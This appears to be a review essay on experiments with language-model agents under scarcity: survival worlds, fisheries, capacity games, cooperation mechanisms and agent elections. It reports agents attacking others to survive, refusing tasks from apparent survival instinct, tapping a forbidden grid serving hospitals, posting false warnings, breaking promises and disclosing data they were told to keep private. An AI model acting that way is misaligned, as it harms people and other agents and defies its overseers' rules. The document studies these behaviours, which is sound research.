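Masumori and Ikegami write in their abstract that under extreme scarcity attack rates passed 80% "in the strongest models". In their harsher test, with two agents and no food, only GPT-4o passed 80%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, also among the stronger models in the study, never attacked. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died.

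Just before attacking, one GPT-4o agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Under the rules, sending the message used a unit of energy, and the agent had just described its energy as critically low. The apology gained it nothing, so an agent optimising only for energy would have attacked without sending one. The energy incentive could explain the attack, but the apology looks like something learned from human text.

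In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami tested whether agents would risk their survival to complete a task. They told the agents to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. Nearly every model always complied when the route was safe. When the route led through poison, compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

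Masumori and Ikegami regard the refusals as a sign of a survival instinct. However, the prompt warned that an agent that stepped on poison would die soon, so an agent might turn back because it doubted that it could finish the task. The two incentives in Seryakov's argument can conflict in the same way. An agent that needs to keep enough energy to finish its work may come to protect that energy even when doing so harms the work and its partners.

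### Notes that outlast their writers

Agents in these two worlds cannot leave anything behind, but Seryakov's argument depends on shared records that outlive their writers. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin added such records in *TerraLingua* (2026). Twenty agents start with 50 units of energy each on a 50-by-50 grid, lose 1 unit per step, and live for at most 100 steps. They can eat, reproduce, and give energy to their neighbours or take it from them. They can also leave notes, which the researchers call artefacts, on the grid for others to read, edit, carry or destroy.

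All the agents ran on one mid-sized reasoning model, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Thinking and talking did not use up the agents' energy. In most versions of the experiment, the prompt described the agents as having "no set goal" and listed cooperating, competing and fighting among the things they might do. Each of the eight versions ran five times, for up to 3,000 steps. Claude models then read the logs and labelled what the agents had done, so the behaviour counts below depend on Claude's judgement.

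Agents gave energy to one another in every version, and such acts often outnumbered purely selfish ones. Neither the word "cooperate" in the prompt nor the personality traits the researchers assigned can be the only cause, because agents also shared energy in a version whose prompt contained only the rules and in another that left out the traits. The researchers attribute the bias towards cooperation to the training that makes language models helpful. They had added traits for dominance and dishonesty partly to counteract this bias.

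Some of the sharing involved no sacrifice. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes agents near the end of their lives that passed on their remaining energy with a farewell message. An agent about to die of old age has no use for energy, just as the simulated hunter-gatherers that could not store food had no use for a surplus.

#### What the notes did

Many notes recorded useful facts, such as where to find food. One agent left markers to find its own way around the grid, and later agents used them to navigate and find food. Such use is close to Seryakov's strongest case, the reuse of finished results.

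In other notes, agents proposed ways to share energy. In one run, early greetings led to offers of collaboration, then to a protocol for sharing energy and finally to a detailed plan. In another example, an agent wrote a note inviting readers to activate an "energy sharing hub" to transfer 10 units. But the note was only text, so energy moved only if readers chose to give it themselves. Agents also used notes to give orders and to reject them, and one agent posted a false warning about poor food supplies to keep rivals away.

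To test the effect of the notes, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write notes but not read them. Sharing, joint action and division of labour all declined, and agents took energy from one another far more often than in any other version. Readable notes therefore seem to have encouraged cooperation, but they did not create the inclination to cooperate, since some sharing continued without them.

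More cooperation did not mean longer survival. Populations that could not read notes lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main version. The researchers suggest that agents made steadier decisions when they had less to read. If so, shared records can shorten survival even when reading them uses no energy.

In the version where writing a note used 10 units of energy, a fifth of an agent's starting supply, populations died out quickly. The agents apparently kept writing notes when they had no energy to spare. This is another sign that language models do not economise just because the rules deduct energy for an action.

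#### Plenty and aggression

Seven of the eight versions had scarce food, clustered in a few areas. In the version with plentiful food spread across the grid, groups showed the most aggression and displays of dominance. Agents took energy from those that entered their territory and interacted more often with agents outside their own group. The researchers conclude that moderate scarcity promotes coordination because it makes joint strategies more valuable, while plentiful food lets agents defend their own territory.

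That conclusion is uncertain because agents in the version with plentiful food could also look back over 20 steps, while those in the main version saw only the latest one. A fairer comparison is with a version that combined the longer memory with scarce food. Agents in both long-memory versions gave energy more often than agents in the others, so the longer memory probably explains some of the giving. With the longer memory, populations lasted 419 steps on average when food was plentiful and 755 when it was scarce, so plentiful food did not make them last longer. But the researchers give no figures for how much of the aggression remains when memory is the same.

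### Why the findings on scarcity differ

Scarcity had mixed effects in the Energy Society, led some models to kill in Masumori and Ikegami's world, and seemed to help agents coordinate in TerraLingua. These findings need not conflict, because the experiments used different kinds of agents and scarcity.

| Study | Agents' goal | What costs energy | The scarce condition | What agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
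| Hansen and colleagues | Own energy or the group's total | Every token written | Six questions a day for five agents | Gave nothing with the selfish goal, and about as much as before with the group goal |
| Masumori and Ikegami | None | Moving, waiting, sending messages | Two agents with 20 units each and no food | Attacked, shared or searched together, depending on the model |
| *TerraLingua* | None in most versions | Each step, and reproduction | Limited food in a few areas | Shared energy and coordinated through notes |

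The severity of the scarcity explains much of the difference between the two studies. In TerraLingua, hungry agents could still find food, and two agents that shared what they knew could both eat. In Masumori and Ikegami's harshest test, there was no food to find. An agent with 20 units of energy could last about 20 steps by waiting, and it could get more only from its neighbour.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) varies severity within a single world. Agents lost a fixed number of units each turn as upkeep and could trade with one another. They made 11 or 12 trades in 60 turns when upkeep was 2 units, 29 when it was 5, 16 when it was 6 and 8 when it was 7. Cooperation therefore peaked at moderate pressure, as it did among the hunter-gatherers.

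The number of trades falls at the end because the agents died. With an upkeep of 7, the game lasted only 20 turns, but agents made 0.4 trades per turn, about twice the rate at an upkeep of 2. Hardship did not make them less willing to trade while they were alive. These counts seem to come from one run at each upkeep level, except for two at the lowest, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

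The effect of a shortage also depends on whether it limits the resource that an agent would use to help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) varied the number of turns that agents had for their own tasks. With 15 turns, agents did favours for others in 86% of cases without being told to. With 8 turns the rate fell to 43%, and with 4 turns it fell to zero, while the agents still completed 98% of their own tasks. Explicitly telling the agents to help raised the rate to 87% with the same 4 turns.

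So the agents had enough turns to help, but chose to stop when turns were short. They helped by default, for reasons other than the budget, and a tight budget suppressed this. This is nearly the opposite of Seryakov's prediction but does not refute it, because his agents would help in order to save energy, whereas these agents used up turns by helping. When helping brings no return, a tighter budget should reduce it.

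The choice of model can matter as much as scarcity. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested 11 models in groups of four copies. Each agent lost 1 unit of power per turn for 13 turns. It could draw on a shared battery, transfer power to others, or tap a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the models used the forbidden grid, but not the other six. Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when power was scarce, while Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever used it.

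None of the 11 models transferred a meaningful amount of power to others, whether power was scarce or plentiful. In the scarce condition, all four agents could have survived by taking equal shares from the battery. The 11 included Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that gave energy away in most of Masumori and Ikegami's trials. A difference in the rules may explain the contrast. Agents in Mohammadi and Yavari's world had to travel to the same table before one could give power to another, while those in Masumori and Ikegami's already stood side by side and had a line for sharing in every reply form.

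Sharing was common when the designers made it easy and free to talk, as in TerraLingua. In the Energy Society, agents had to talk and doing so used energy, so the communication meant to help them exhausted them. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), simulated traders with little stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending misleading or otherwise improper messages, although the link weakened when other models judged the messages.

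## Language-model agents that share a limited resource

An agent in the Energy Society could deplete its own energy but not another agent's. When agents share a server, a power line or a lake, all of them can lose if they take too much at once. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of five agents that handle images, text, video, code and voice on one server. Requests that are individually reasonable can together exceed the server's capacity.

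### The capacity game

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reduces the problem of sharing a limited resource to a simple game. In each round, N agents decide separately whether to request one unit from a system that can serve C of them. If C or fewer make a request, those agents each gain a point and the others each lose one. If more than C do, the system overloads and the scores reverse. The agents know N and C and see how many requests there were in the last five to ten rounds, but they can't talk to one another.

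Mori and Johnson compared the agents with coin-flippers, each of which makes a request with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With ten agents and a capacity of five, each flips a fair coin. The system overloads when six or more make a request, which happens in 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 386 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes, or 37.7% of the time.

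A simple rota would bring that to zero. If five agents make requests in odd rounds and the other five in even rounds, the system never overloads and no capacity is wasted. Each agent scores in half the rounds, compared with about 38% when every agent decides by coin flip. An agent that requests out of turn gains nothing, because a sixth request overloads the system and the agent still doesn't score. Selfish agents would therefore have no reason to break the rota, but in this game they would have to find it without communicating.

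Mori and Johnson did not find spontaneous cooperative coalitions among language-model agents sharing a limited resource. They ran their game 43 times with three or four agents, a capacity of one or two, and 30 to 100 rounds. With four agents and a capacity of two, agents choosing by coin flip would overload the system in 31.25% of rounds. Small models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8%, and larger ones (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%.

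Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reasoned too much alike. If the last two rounds were quiet, for example, they may all conclude that the next one will be quiet too, and all make a request. More capable models may be better at finding such patterns and therefore more likely to make the same choice at the same time.

The scoring rule may also have contributed to the overloads. It encourages requests because an agent loses as much by holding back when there is room as by joining an overload. If four selfish agents each make requests at random with the same probability, and none can do better by changing its own, each makes a request 65% of the time under these rules and the system overloads in 57% of rounds. The result for the small models was close to this, so they may have done roughly what their incentives encouraged. The scoring rule doesn't explain why the larger models did worse.

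### Three kinds of agent

Mori and Johnson also sorted all 154 agents from the 43 runs into three groups according to how they behaved.

| Group | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Rounds with a request during an overload | Longest wait for a unit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 74% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 21% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 18% | 74 rounds |

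The names are misleading, since the "aggressive" agents did best and caused relatively little trouble. The opportunistic agents asked nearly every time and were usually part of an overload. The conservative agents asked so rarely that three of them received no units for 100 rounds.

Much of this split came from the researchers' prompts, which gave each agent one of six personalities, ranging from cautious to optimistic. Nearly three quarters of the optimists became opportunistic, and 58% of the risk-averse agents became conservative. In games with three agents and a capacity of one, all-optimist groups overloaded the system in 89% of rounds. All-risk-averse groups did so in 25%, about the same as coin flips.

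The comparison of large and small models is also shaky. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other conditions varied between the runs, and they give no margins of error. Two of the figures may also conflict. Capacity was two, so an overload required requests from at least three of the four agents. If 72.5% of rounds overloaded, the average agent must have made requests during overloads in at least 54% of rounds. But in one set of games with four large-model agents, 19 of the 20 agents fell into the aggressive group, whose members made requests during overloads in only 21% of rounds on average. If these were the same games, at least one figure must be wrong.

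In an earlier version of the game, agents could talk. According to Mori and Johnson, the 20 agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) formed social groups through their conversations, and demand hovered slightly above capacity, so talking doesn't automatically produce a rota either.

### When learning and groups help

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested what happens when agents differ, learn and form groups. The seven agents in this version ran on tiny models with 124 to 410 million parameters, such as GPT-2. Each model took a sequence of recent request counts and predicted the next one. Separate code turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. Each agent also had a disposition, a number between 0 and 1 that set how far it followed the prediction or did the opposite.

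Johnson started with identical agents that flipped coins, then added different models, learning and groups. Learning let an agent change its disposition over time. In the version with groups, agents joined others with similar dispositions and switched groups if theirs did badly.

The effects reversed at a capacity of about half the number of agents. Below that point, agents with different models and learning overloaded the system more often than coin flips did, and forming groups reduced the overloads somewhat. Above it, the same agents had almost no overloads, and forming groups increased them slightly. With 15 agents, groups cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 and raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10.

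The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Demand swings more when agents move together, roughly in proportion to the sum of the squares of the group sizes. That sum is 7 for seven independent agents, 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for the usual split and 49 if all seven act as one. When capacity is low, a large swing easily causes an overload, so the usual split is better than all seven acting as one but worse than seven independent agents. When capacity is higher, it can easily accommodate a group of three.

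The version with groups had almost no overloads when capacity was plentiful, but demand stayed at around three or four requests even when the system could serve more, so some capacity went unused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) also report agents taking too little in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

The comparison favours coin flips when resources are scarce, because Johnson set the coin-flippers' request rate to match capacity, which solved much of the problem for them. A designer who knows the capacity and the number of agents can set the rate this way, but agents that meet on the open internet may know neither.

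Johnson also reports that some agents "profit handsomely" while the system fails. With a capacity of one, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that followed their predictions won 84.2% of the time. Because the scoring rule counts holding back during an overload as a win, most of these wins must have come from staying away, which earned the agents points but none of the resource.

### Whether a "tribe" is a coalition

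Both papers call their groups tribes, after the rival boys in *Lord of the Flies*. These tribes are types of behaviour, and agents that merely behave alike don't form a coalition. Mori and Johnson's agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that the other players were language models. No game had more than four agents, so most members of a tribe of 38 to 74 agents never met.

The groups in Johnson's second paper did affect their members' choices, which makes them more like coalitions. But Johnson wrote the code that formed the groups, and notes that whether such agents would form groups on their own is still an open question.

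Agents' behaviour alone doesn't always show whether they are coordinating. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, therefore examine agents' hidden states, the numbers inside a neural network as it processes its input. For each pair of agents, they estimate the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one agent's hidden state from the other's. They then divide the agents into groups by separating them where the mutual information is lowest.

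In one test, 12 simple agents trained in three groups of four and earned rewards for choosing the same action as the rest of their group. The method separated the groups cleanly in four of five runs. When two agents swapped groups, rewards soon recovered and gave no lasting sign of the change, but the agents' hidden states showed the new membership in all five runs.

In a second test, Berg and colleagues trained 12 agents, each to copy one of three fixed rules, with no contact between them. Agents that had learned the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time. K-means, the sorting procedure that Mori and Johnson used to find their tribes, sorted the agents into three perfect groups. The hidden-state method found no meaningful boundary, since links within its proposed groups were only 1% stronger than links between them.

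That correct result depended on giving each agent different inputs during the measurement. When all the agents received the same inputs, the hidden-state method also reported groups that didn't exist. In the capacity game, every agent sees the same history of requests, so the method could easily report coordination when the agents only share a history.

Even the method's successes show shared information rather than cooperation. In the first test, the members of each group received the same target as part of their input, which could link their hidden states without any contact. Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a language model, but the "agents" were four names in a text that a single small model was reading. The method may help investigators find groups worth examining. To show that a group is a coalition, they would still need evidence that its members affect one another, for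 example by silencing one member and checking whether the others change.

### Fishing from the same lake

In the capacity game, each round starts with the same supply, but overusing a common-pool resource leaves less for later rounds. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this problem, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim. In its best-known scenario, five copies of one language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to that limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

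The five agents can each catch 10 tons a month from a full lake, or 120 tons in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, nothing remains. Several models, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of every run, and their agents ended with an average of 20 tons each.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. Most of the other models never did. These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the experiment showed that agents could conserve a resource without being told to cooperate.

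Communication reduced overuse by 21%, and 62% of the conversation was negotiation. When a newcomer with a selfish goal joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in one run the four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Agents also did much better when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which includes the largest total catch the stock can sustain. The improvement may therefore have come from this calculation or from the moral idea.

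Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, repeated the fishery simulation with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish a round. When the lake could supply 50 units, the agents completed all 12 rounds without any agent starving in 52.5% of runs. When the supply gradually fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents, they never did.

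Rehm also let agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. When resources were plentiful, this raised the success rate to 75%, although the gain could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. In severe scarcity, the rate reached only 2.5%. The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely approved it. A shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly by helping the group keep all five members alive.

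### Agents that have to work out the payoffs

A language model's training data may include many discussions of overfishing and game theory, so the model could solve a problem like GovSim by reproducing a known answer. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, made that harder by hiding the rule that connects actions to results.

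In the fishery, each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1. Its catch depends on its effort and on how many fish there are, and the fish grow back fastest when the lake is half full. The agents don't receive the formulas for catch and regrowth, but they know that they must eat a fixed amount each day and will die if their total payoff falls below zero. They also see how hard others fished and how well they did, so they can learn from the successful ones. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and each round they propose and vote on a rule for the whole community.

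Gupta and colleagues gave agents either altruistic starting beliefs ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ones ("Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant"). They tested seven models in a harsh environment, where fish grew back slowly, and in a rich one, and ran each combination ten times. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish ran out or any agent starved.

| Models | Harsh environment | Rich environment |
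|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer with altruistic beliefs | Often lasted nearly 50 rounds, longer than every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Lasted longer with altruistic beliefs | Usually lasted about 30 rounds, whatever their starting beliefs |
| Four smaller models | Collapsed early, whatever their starting beliefs | Often lasted longer with selfish beliefs |

Altruism could be harmful in the rich environment because some agents caught so little that they starved. DeepSeek-R1 did best there because it kept adjusting how much it fished, settling on a level after 15 to 20 rounds and later raising it cautiously, while GPT-4o hardly changed its targets. Success therefore depended on finding the right catch as well as on restraint.

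Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the design in turn to see which mattered, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups with neither a vote on a common rule nor information about successful peers lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Information about peers alone raised the average only to 17.6, perhaps because agents copied whoever was currently doing well, including overfishers. The vote alone raised it to 27.1 rounds, and to 38.2 for groups that started with selfish beliefs.

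The benefit of voting depended on the model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32.3. The effect of punishment is less clear. Gupta and colleagues switched it off for simple agents that followed fixed rules, and their cooperation then declined faster. They didn't report the same test for language models.

The agents wrote their own rules, but the researchers set up the vote and announced the winning rule to everyone. They then prompted the agents to base their fishing on both their own belief and the community's policy. These results show that a shared rule can help selfishly inclined agents conserve a resource, but not that such agents would create a way of making rules, or follow a rule, without being told to.

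### Which mechanisms make cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, by contrast, the agents know the exact payoffs and are told to maximise their own points. The researchers change the rules so that cooperating can be in an agent's own interest. They test six models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which three players can contribute to a common fund.

Besides repeated play with the same partner, they tried reputation, mediators and contracts. With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before. A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of agents that hand over their decisions, and it can cooperate only if the others have handed over theirs too. A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the agents.

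The prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract works. Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays it 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

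The researchers proved that all these mechanisms can sustain cooperation among selfish players if repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputations include information about partners' earlier partners. But everyone defecting is also stable, so they couldn't use the proof to predict which mechanisms would work best with real models.

The table scales payoffs in the four games so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column is the average after a simulation in which higher-scoring models become more common.

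| Mechanism | All six models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | GPT-4o | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.26 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.34 | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
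| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

A model can score above 1 with contracts because it may receive payments from others. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. But the game enforced whatever they chose, and agents on the open internet couldn't rely on such enforcement.

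Seryakov's argument relies on agents rating one another, so the weak results for reputation are a problem for it. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, although a shorter future gives them less reason to protect their reputation. Evidently they didn't use reputation in the way the theory requires. Agents also did better when they saw only their partner's record than when they saw more information.

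In single games without any of these mechanisms, five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games, and the others exploited it. The models' explanations almost never mentioned trust or the common good. The prompt told them to maximise their own points, so the results don't show how they would behave without that instruction. They suggest that a capable model will follow a selfish goal if given one, and that cooperative habits learned from human text won't necessarily stop it.

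The simulated selection shows what could happen if users kept switching to the agents that earned them the most. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, GPT-4o disappeared from the population and the little cooperation there was nearly vanished. With repeated play, a mediator or contracts, selection removed the models that defected or used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal.

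## Experiments on whether agents make their own rules

Two studies from 2026 give agents more freedom to make their own rules than the fishery experiments and *CoopEval* did. Both 2026 studies give agents work and something scarce to compete for, then record which deals and rules the agents add.

### Six agents that live on paid work

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang put six identical agents in a world that lasts up to 25 days. Three tasks are available each day, taken from Google's computer security competitions. A checker confirms each answer, and only confirmed answers create new energy. An agent's energy changes from day to day as follows:

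energy tomorrow = energy today − 3 − 0.08 × calls to its model + pay for confirmed work + energy received − energy given away

Suppose an agent has 10 units, makes 25 calls, earns 14 for an easy task and gives 1 unit away. It ends the day with 10 − 3 − 2 + 14 − 1 = 18.

In the 12 main worlds, each agent made about 23 calls a day, which used about 4.9 units. Without earnings, its starting 38 units would last just under eight days. The three daily tasks were worth 70 units in total, more than twice what six agents used in a day. But the agents solved only 62 tasks across all 12 worlds, and judging by the total units earned, at least 54 of these were the easiest kind. On average, an agent earned about 1.2 units a day and lasted 11 days.

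Zhang and Shang also ran one world without productive work. It still had energy balances, daily charges, elections and a leader who chose resources for the group. The agents posted 76 public messages and sent 7 private ones, but no agent gave energy to another. Zhang and Shang conclude that communication, government and a way to transfer energy were not enough to produce exchange without work.

This result comes from only one world, and all six of its agents stopped because they reached a separate limit on model calls while they still had energy. Zhang and Shang point out that the lack of transfers therefore can't be explained by agents running out of energy. But the agents may not have needed more energy, and receiving it could not have raised their limit on calls.

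In the 12 worlds with work, agents made 86 transfers, though two worlds had none. The average transfer was 1.6 units, about a third of what an agent used in a day. Agents that did not have enough energy for their next daily charge received 34 of the transfers, and in 30 of those cases the recipient was still active after the charge. Agents also made 18 loans, in which they wrote about a debt and the borrower sent energy back within a day.

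These transfers show mutual aid and a simple form of credit, but the agents, like those in the Energy Society, could not save energy by reusing one another's results.

### Power over the tasks

The agents could campaign, stand for office and vote in all 12 worlds. In six of them, the winner decided which agents got the day's tasks. In the other six, the winner had no power and the program assigned tasks at random. Because the elections worked the same way, the comparison isolates the effect of giving the winner control over tasks.

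Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has everything. They averaged the coefficients for tasks received and energy held. Giving the winner real power raised this average by 0.085 overall, by 0.122 in the worlds running on OpenAI's GPT and by 0.047 in those running on DeepSeek. Only 10 of the 400 possible ways of shuffling the labels among the worlds gave a difference at least as large, which just met the standard the researchers had registered in advance.

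Most of the increase was in energy, where the coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for the number of tasks. Elected agents also gave themselves more of the work. But the group benefited somewhat from having a leader with power. On average, tasks went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days, and the longest time any agent went without work fell by 1.5 days.

Agents made deals over tasks only where the winning candidate had the power to deliver. In the six worlds with a powerful office, candidates promised access to tasks 10 times, and agents completed three trades of a vote for a task. In the six worlds with a powerless office, nobody promised a task. One candidate offered another agent first pick of the three tasks in return for its support. The candidate won but gave the tasks to three other agents, and later admitted in writing that it had broken its promise.

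Zhang and Shang checked such statements against the program's records, which few of these studies do. A simple text search found 169 apparent promises, but many were only requests or hypothetical offers. Under stricter rules, 54 promises remained across all 24 worlds with tasks, 12 of which were run as further tests. Agents kept 15 of these promises and clearly broke 2. A promise counted as broken only if the candidate won, controlled the tasks and withheld the promised task even though all the promise's conditions had been met, so most of the other 37 probably never came due.

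### Removing the reason to share

Zhang and Shang ran three more sets of four worlds to find out what caused the sharing. They compared each set with four matching worlds in which energy worked normally and the winner had power.

The first set of experiments removed the instruction to survive from the prompt, and the second replaced political words with neutral symbols. Rescues and competition for office hardly changed. In the third set, agents could still see and transfer energy, but running out no longer stopped them. Transfers fell from 41 to 1 and rescues from 12 to none.

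This is some of the best evidence that an energy budget can make language-model agents share, but it doesn't show whether they share out of self-interest or kindness. Making energy symbolic removed the danger that agents had been rescuing one another from, so any agent that responded to need would have stopped helping, whichever motive it had.

The fall in transfers also came almost entirely from one model, GPT. Zhang and Shang's figures for each model imply that the two GPT worlds accounted for 39 of the overall drop of 40 transfers. The DeepSeek agents had hardly shared energy to begin with.

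The evidence on loans is weaker still. The four matching worlds had 12 loans, all between GPT agents. Agents made only one loan when the researchers removed the survival instruction, and only one when they changed the political words. Either the wording mattered as much as the energy did, or the loans depended on chance events in two worlds.

Agents still competed for tasks when energy was symbolic. They promised access to tasks 36 times, compared with 9 in the matching worlds, and held 89 contested elections. All the additional promises came from the DeepSeek worlds. Part of the increase was probably because no agent dropped out, which left more candidates and more days for making promises.

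Energy cannot explain this competition, since the units the agents received for tasks no longer had any use. The agents may have competed for tasks because solving them was their job, which would fit the incentive to finish them. They may also have campaigned because candidates in human accounts of elections often make promises to voters.

### Five programmers and one machine

The agents in *AI Agent Economics* had little to do besides work and politics. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to negotiate while doing long programming jobs. Its aim was to examine, under controlled conditions, the kind of rules that agents at OpenAI had devised in a real computer system.

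Five coding agents share one machine, and each has its own job of rebuilding a program's source code from a working copy of the program and its documentation. An agent can run the original program, compile its own code or test anything only during its turn on the machine, and each turn lasts at most five minutes.

In the basic version, an agent has 25 minutes for each job and does up to four jobs in a row. The clock runs while the agent works and while it waits in the queue. If all five agents are always working or waiting, each gets only about five minutes on the machine per job.

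An auction sets the order of turns. Each agent states the place it wants in the queue, how long a turn it needs, and how much it will pay from a budget of 1,000 credits, renewed for every job. The agents explain their requests and may send private messages. Each agent then votes on a complete order, and the program turns the votes into a schedule. Every agent that gets a turn pays its own bid, whatever its place in the queue.

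Kumar and colleagues told the agents to treat price as the main consideration, so that any other lasting rule would be one the agents had added. They also told the agents to keep their remaining time and credits private.

Negotiation does not use up an agent's time in SCARCE. When it did, some agents regarded it as a "negotiation tax" and avoided it, which supports the objection that agents will talk less when talking uses their own resources. The rules in SCARCE therefore developed only after the designers had removed that obstacle.

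### Debts, coalitions and tie-breaks

The agents first had to settle ties, since several often bid the same amount. In one group, an agent proposed ranking tied bidders by task number because every agent could apply that rule without discussion. Another agent later cited this ranking as the group's established rule.

A group of agents running on the Chinese model Kimi K3 developed a longer list of rules. The highest bid went first, and ties were broken by the shorter turn, then the nearer deadline, and finally seniority. In round 28, two agents each bid all 1,000 credits. One could have claimed first place by seniority, but it declined because its rival had the shorter turn and the nearer deadline, which both ranked higher. To apply the deadline rule, the agents told one another their deadlines, although the researchers had instructed them not to.

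Putting the shorter job first reduces waiting. If one agent needs 60 seconds and another needs 240, the agent that goes second waits 60 seconds when the shorter job runs first and 240 seconds when the longer one does. The agents chose this rule themselves but did not invent it. Computer scientists have long known it, and all eight models in the study used it, including the cheapest ones.

Other arrangements were between particular agents. In a run with the model GLM-5.3, two agents tied for first place. One gave way, and the other promised to support it the next time they tied exactly. They tied again a round later, each bidding 350 credits for 240 seconds. The agent that owed the favour wrote in its private reasoning that it was "honoring it in full".

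Yet in its messages that round, the same agent argued that it should go first. Kumar and colleagues used language models to classify what agents wrote, so a round can count as reciprocity in the study's figures because an agent talked about a debt, even if it is unclear how firmly the agent meant to honour it.

The table gives the percentage of rounds in the first job in which each behaviour appeared. Reciprocity means conceding something in return for a later favour. A round counts towards coalition formation if agents explicitly made a continuing arrangement. It counts towards reputation if an agent considered how others would later judge its choice.

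| Model | Reciprocity | Coalition formation | Loyalty to a coalition | Reputation | Exclusionary coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 11% | 30% | 2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 9% | 1% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
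| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three models are cheaper, and Kimi K2.6 is an older flagship. All eight faced the same kind of auction and the same shortage of machine time, so scarcity alone did not produce these relationships. When Kumar and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from high to the maximum, the model used more kinds of strategy but still formed no coalitions and repaid no favours.

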